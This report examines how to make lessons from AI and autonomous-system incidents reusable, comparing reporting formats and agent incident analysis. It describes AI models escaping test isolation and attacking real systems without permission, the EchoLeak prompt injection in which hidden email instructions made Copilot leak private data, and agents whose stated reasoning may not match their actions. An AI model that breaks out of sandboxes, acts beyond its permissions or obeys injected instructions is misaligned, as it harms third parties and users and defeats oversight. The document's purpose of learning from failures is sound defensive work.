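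Weapons meet some of the conditions for sharing lessons, despite their secrecy. Many units use the same Patriot or Maven software, and a military can order all of them to install a fix. But the investigators usually belong to the organization that made the mistake, and enemies want to read their findings. A military could run a confidential reporting system for strikes without publishing anything, but it would work only if crews filed reports more often than Army helicopter crews near Washington did in their own system.

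## What would make a lesson reusable?

NASA's analysts turn a pilot's report into an alert that an airline or airport can act on. Few failures of autonomous systems lead to such alerts, so an engineer at another company usually has to work out what to check. A better record would list most of those checks.

### What the record has to contain

To use another organization's lesson, an engineer needs:

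- the mechanism, meaning the steps that led from the fault to the harm;
- the conditions under which those steps can happen;
- the safeguards that should have stopped them, and why they didn't;
- the version of the system;
- the evidence for the explanation;
- the remedy;
- the limits of the claim, including what the investigators don't know.

Leaving out one item can make the rest of a lesson useless. In 1991 the Army warned Patriot crews about long running times but did not say how many hours were too many. After the first 737 MAX crash, pilots received a remedy that could fail at high speed, and stating that limit clearly might have helped the second crew.

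The conditions under which a failure occurred matter especially for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's slides for a workshop on AI incidents (2026), an AI system's behavior depends heavily on its data, its components and the setting in which people use it. A fault in a hospital's chatbot may therefore never appear at a bank that uses the same model.

The record should also include the safeguards that worked, because another company may not have them. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) recommend mandatory reporting of near misses partly because they can reveal what prevented the harm.

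### Four proposed formats

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Dixon and Frase compared AI databases with reporting systems in transportation, healthcare and cybersecurity, then wrote their list of components for CSET. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields, four of them for the submitter's private details. The newest format is a 2026 template by Sidhu and colleagues.

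| Part of the lesson | Perset and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Agarwal and Nene | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Required: how the AI relates to the incident. Optional: faults in the data or model | Technical and other contributing factors | Causes | Required: suspected contributing factors |
| Conditions | Optional: task, industry, level of autonomy | Purpose, sector, location | Purpose, sector, location | Required: intended use. Optional: actual use and setup |
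| Failed safeguards | No field | Safeguards in place beforehand | No field | Optional: known safety measures |
| Version | Optional | Only through attached technical documents | Yes | Required |
| Evidence | Required: supporting material | Technical documents | Links to news articles | Labels for how certain dates and numbers are |
| Remedy | Optional: action taken | Response to the incident | No field | No field in the initial form |
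| Limits of the claim | No field | No field | No field | Partly, through the same labels |

A report could satisfy all seven mandatory OECD criteria without identifying the AI system, its developer or the date. Perset and colleagues wrote mainly for policymakers, and policymakers may care more about who was harmed than about which software version was running. They also chose ten of the criteria because at least three of four existing frameworks used them. This choice makes records easier to compare but favors information that databases already collect.

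Dixon and Frase cover the most information. But a list of the safeguards in place doesn't explain why they failed, and they would leave much of that explanation to an independent agency modeled on the NTSB. Agarwal and Nene add the version and the cause, but they limit the summary to 250 words, which is barely enough to describe the Tempe software failure.

The template by Sidhu and colleagues handles uncertainty best. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and a shared ID links the first report to later ones. Reporters also separate their description of what the system did from what they think caused it, so the description can still be useful if the first explanation turns out to be wrong.

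Some fields should be optional, because a company that has three days to report won't know the root cause. Writing a full lesson for every incident would also be expensive. If a regulator receives 500 reports a year and each lesson takes an engineer two weeks, the work would occupy 20 full-time engineers, assuming 50 working weeks a year. Two engineers could cover the most useful tenth, and the remaining reports would still help with counting incidents.

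### What investigators need from an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its mistakes can be hard to trace because the fault may lie in its training, in the text it read or in the code around it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into three groups and lists the information an investigator needs for each.

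| Kind of cause | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factor, from the agent's training or design | A filter misses a malicious instruction | The developer's standing instructions to the model, logs from each component, a history of changes |
| Contextual factor, from the task or surroundings | A web page contains hidden instructions | The user's request, the outside text the agent read, the tools' versions and errors |
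| Cognitive error, in how the agent handled the task | The agent overlooks or misinterprets a request | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" as a label for what the agent visibly did, without assuming that agents think like people. They warn that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators should compare that reasoning with the agent's actions.

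They apply the method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes, and an investigator would need the full logs to determine which is correct.

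Full logs can contain private messages and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest putting an edited version in the incident report and keeping the complete logs for investigators who ask. The report should also give the exact version of the model and any settings that affect how it runs, so that investigators can try to reproduce the failure.

This only works if developers keep the logs long enough. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and it had agreements with some customers to store nothing. If a customer discovers a failure after six weeks, the evidence may be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling someone's money, though this costs more and increases the risk to privacy.

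Other developers rarely need the logs. To test for a flaw like EchoLeak, they could put a harmless hidden instruction in a test email and see whether their own assistant follows it.

### One lesson from the AI test incidents

The 2026 incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during security tests are a good trial of the seven-part record because the models reached the internet in different ways. In the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. OpenAI's models instead escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026). In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*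 (2026).

One lesson could cover all of them:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | During a hacking test, a model had or found a route to the internet and acted against real systems without permission |
| Conditions | The task involves breaking into systems, and testers have often switched off the model's usual cyber safeguards. The route may come from a configuration error, a flaw in the isolation or the testers' own choice |
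| Failed safeguards | Anthropic's tests lacked the intended isolation, and OpenAI's models broke through theirs. Telling Claude that it was in a simulation did not protect real systems |
| Version | Several Claude and OpenAI models. A full record would identify each model and each version of the test environment |
| Evidence | Disclosures by the two companies and the UK institute. Anthropic also searched its past test transcripts |
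| Remedy | Check from inside the environment, before every run, that it can't reach the internet. Add a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. If a test needs the internet, allow only approved addresses. Stop the run at any unexpected connection |
| Limits | The remedies follow from the mechanism, not from a trial of how well they work. A check can miss a route that nobody thought to try |

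Another laboratory could check its own setup against this table in a few days. An attacker would gain little from it, because it leaves out the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited and how they broke in.

Part of this lesson has already moved between companies. After OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found a different fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the incidents on July 30 and encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. Asking whether any test had reached the outside world was more useful than looking only for OpenAI's particular flaw, which would probably have led Anthropic to miss its own open connections.

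The record also had to change because Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company later searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. A laboratory that copied only the July report would have had an incomplete account and might have copied a search method that missed a case. The record may change again, because Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents.

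### Rules or principles?

The table's remedy is mostly a set of rules. A principle drawn from the same incidents might be "Never rely on the model to recognize that a target is real." The rules are easier to check, but the principle also covers routes nobody has thought of.

In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, a study for the Engineering X program, Denyer and Pilbeam examined the choice between stating a lesson as a rule and stating it as a principle. They recruited 30 British safety experts, split them into two panels and held three 90-minute online workshops with each. The experts discussed 77 failures they knew about and suggested ways to prevent similar ones. Denyer and Pilbeam grouped the suggestions into 18 categories and wrote a rule and a principle for each. For responsibility, the rule was to set out everyone's role in a chart, and the principle was to build a culture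 of shared responsibility for safety.

The experts then rated all 36 practices from 1 to 5 for importance and ease of implementation. They generally considered the principles more important and the rules easier to implement. Average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.76 for importance and from 1.95 to 3.9 for ease. The hardest practices required strong relationships, an understanding of the whole system or a willingness to give up some control.

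These scores are opinions, and the study did not measure whether either kind of advice prevented accidents. The wording may also have affected the results, since almost anyone would call a culture of shared responsibility important, and two of the 18 categories in the published table have identical wording. The result on ease is more convincing because it matches other cases. Engineers struggled to apply the lesson "configuration is code," whereas British hospitals could follow an instruction to supply vincristine in drip bags.

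Writing a lesson as both a rule and a principle addresses the problem of vague recommendations and takes little effort. The rule gives the recipient something to do immediately, and the principle helps when the recipient's system is different. Denyer and Pilbeam warn that relying too heavily on rules can lead people to tick boxes without thinking about safety. This can still happen when the record includes both, because a busy recipient may adopt only the rule.

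### Turning incidents into tests

Engineers who think "that couldn't happen to us" can check by running the scenario as a test. The test can stay in use after the people who remember the incident have left, and it doesn't have to reveal how the original system worked. To recreate the Tempe crash scenario, another developer needs to know how a person pushing a bicycle crossed the road, but not how Uber's software classified objects.

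Volvo's simulations of that crash show that this is practical for at least one vehicle incident. Varying the scenario makes the test more useful but requires more runs. If engineers try five values each for the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed, the lighting and the width of the road, they need 5⁴ = 625 runs to cover every combination, which is manageable in a simulator but not on a test track. Someone also has to keep the scenario working as simulators and sensors change.

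Reproducing an AI agent's exact failure is harder than testing another agent for the same weakness. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators may need the same model version, the same surrounding software and privileged access to the model. They suggest secure access programs and point to the UK and US government institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. A developer can test its own assistant with a planted email without any of this. Incident records should therefore include a simple test whenever possible, but the OECD's criteria make the steps to reproduce an incident optional.

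There is still no evidence that such tests reduce harm in real use. A car may pass all 625 versions of one crossing and still fail at a construction site. Incident-based tests are best at preventing known failures from returning, so companies still need other methods to look for new ones.

### Matching one set of categories to another

Mapping is an easy way to deal with incompatible databases. Someone writes a table showing which fields and labels in one database correspond to those in another, and a computer uses it to convert the records. Perset and colleagues did part of this work when they reduced 88 criteria from four frameworks to 29.

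The main weakness of mapping between incident databases is that it cannot supply information nobody recorded. Agarwal and Nene compared their 26 proposed public fields with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and six of the fields, including software version, severity and cause, existed in neither.

Attaching several sets of labels to the same incident avoids losing some of the information that would be lost in converting one set to another, but it takes more work because people have to read and label each case. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), 214 incidents in the database had CSET's harm labels.

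### Removing names and secrets

Removing identifying details addresses the fear of punishment, lawsuits and embarrassment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as one of seven design choices, and draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. Hiding a reporter's name is usually easier than hiding a company's. If only one company runs robotaxis in a city, a report that names the city also identifies the company.

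Editors can replace a city's name with the conditions that mattered, such as "a street with faded lane markings." This takes time and technical judgment. Even careful editing may not protect sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered such information from data that organizations had tried to anonymize. Readers also can't judge an anonymous source or ask it follow-up questions. A trusted organization that knows who sent the report can ask questions on their behalf, as NASA's analysts do.

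Militaries could use a similar approach for classified findings by releasing a short account of the mechanism without targets, sensors or locations. Choosing the level of detail is the hard part. CSET sorted more than 200 public incidents into six broad mechanisms. A military summary that general would be safe to release, but it would give an engineer almost nothing to test. The lesson from Minab, about a correction that never reached the official database, is much more useful and still reveals little about any weapon.

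An official with a security clearance has to spend time writing such a summary, and releasing it may give an enemy a small advantage. The Pentagon has released such summaries, including one on the Kabul strike, but that doesn't show that anyone outside the military used the lessons. Outsiders also can't check whether officials chose the right explanation or the least embarrassing one.

### Showing incidents to designers as they work

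Most of these remedies still depend on a designer deciding to look for old failures. The tool described in *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is meant to bring the failures to the designer instead. It works alongside the software in which people write prompts, the instructions that turn a general AI model into a particular application. It compares the prompt with news articles from the AI Incident Database and displays the most similar ones. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, whom it could affect and what harm it could do.

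The need seems real. In an early study with ten Google employees, three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms when writing prompts, but none of the six without it did.

The main experiment had 42 participants, also from Google. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 14 to each of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, and a written guide that combined two existing resources. Everyone first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summarizer without help. They then used their assigned aid to consider software that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed harms of an article summarizer, again without help. Comparing the first and last lists shows whether people had learned something they could use without the aid.

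| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | 2.42 more |
| Simpler version of Farsight | 3.00 more |
| Written guide | 0.14 fewer |

The increases for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero, not against the change in the group with the guide. Seven raters who did not know which aid each person had used judged the listed harms to be, on average, no more likely or severe than before. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because the raters barely agreed with each other (average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity).

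The experiment also can't show how much the old incidents helped, because both versions of Farsight displayed them together with AI-written descriptions of harms. Some evidence suggests that the incidents weren't the most helpful part. In the early study, participants rated the idea of showing related incidents 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 4.1 for showing uses suggested by AI. A list of the latest incidents, related or not, scored 2.4, the lowest of all the ideas.

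People may not see how even a well-chosen incident applies to their own system. For the software that detects toxic text, Farsight often displayed a report about bias in tools that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Some participants quickly realized that their own software could have the same problem, while others overlooked the report.

Farsight takes little of a designer's time, though people may ignore its warnings if they see too many. Its usefulness depends on the quality of the records it displays. The study measured how many harms people could list in a single session, not whether they changed a product. A stronger trial would give some teams only the AI suggestions and others the suggestions plus matching incidents, then compare what each team fixed before release.
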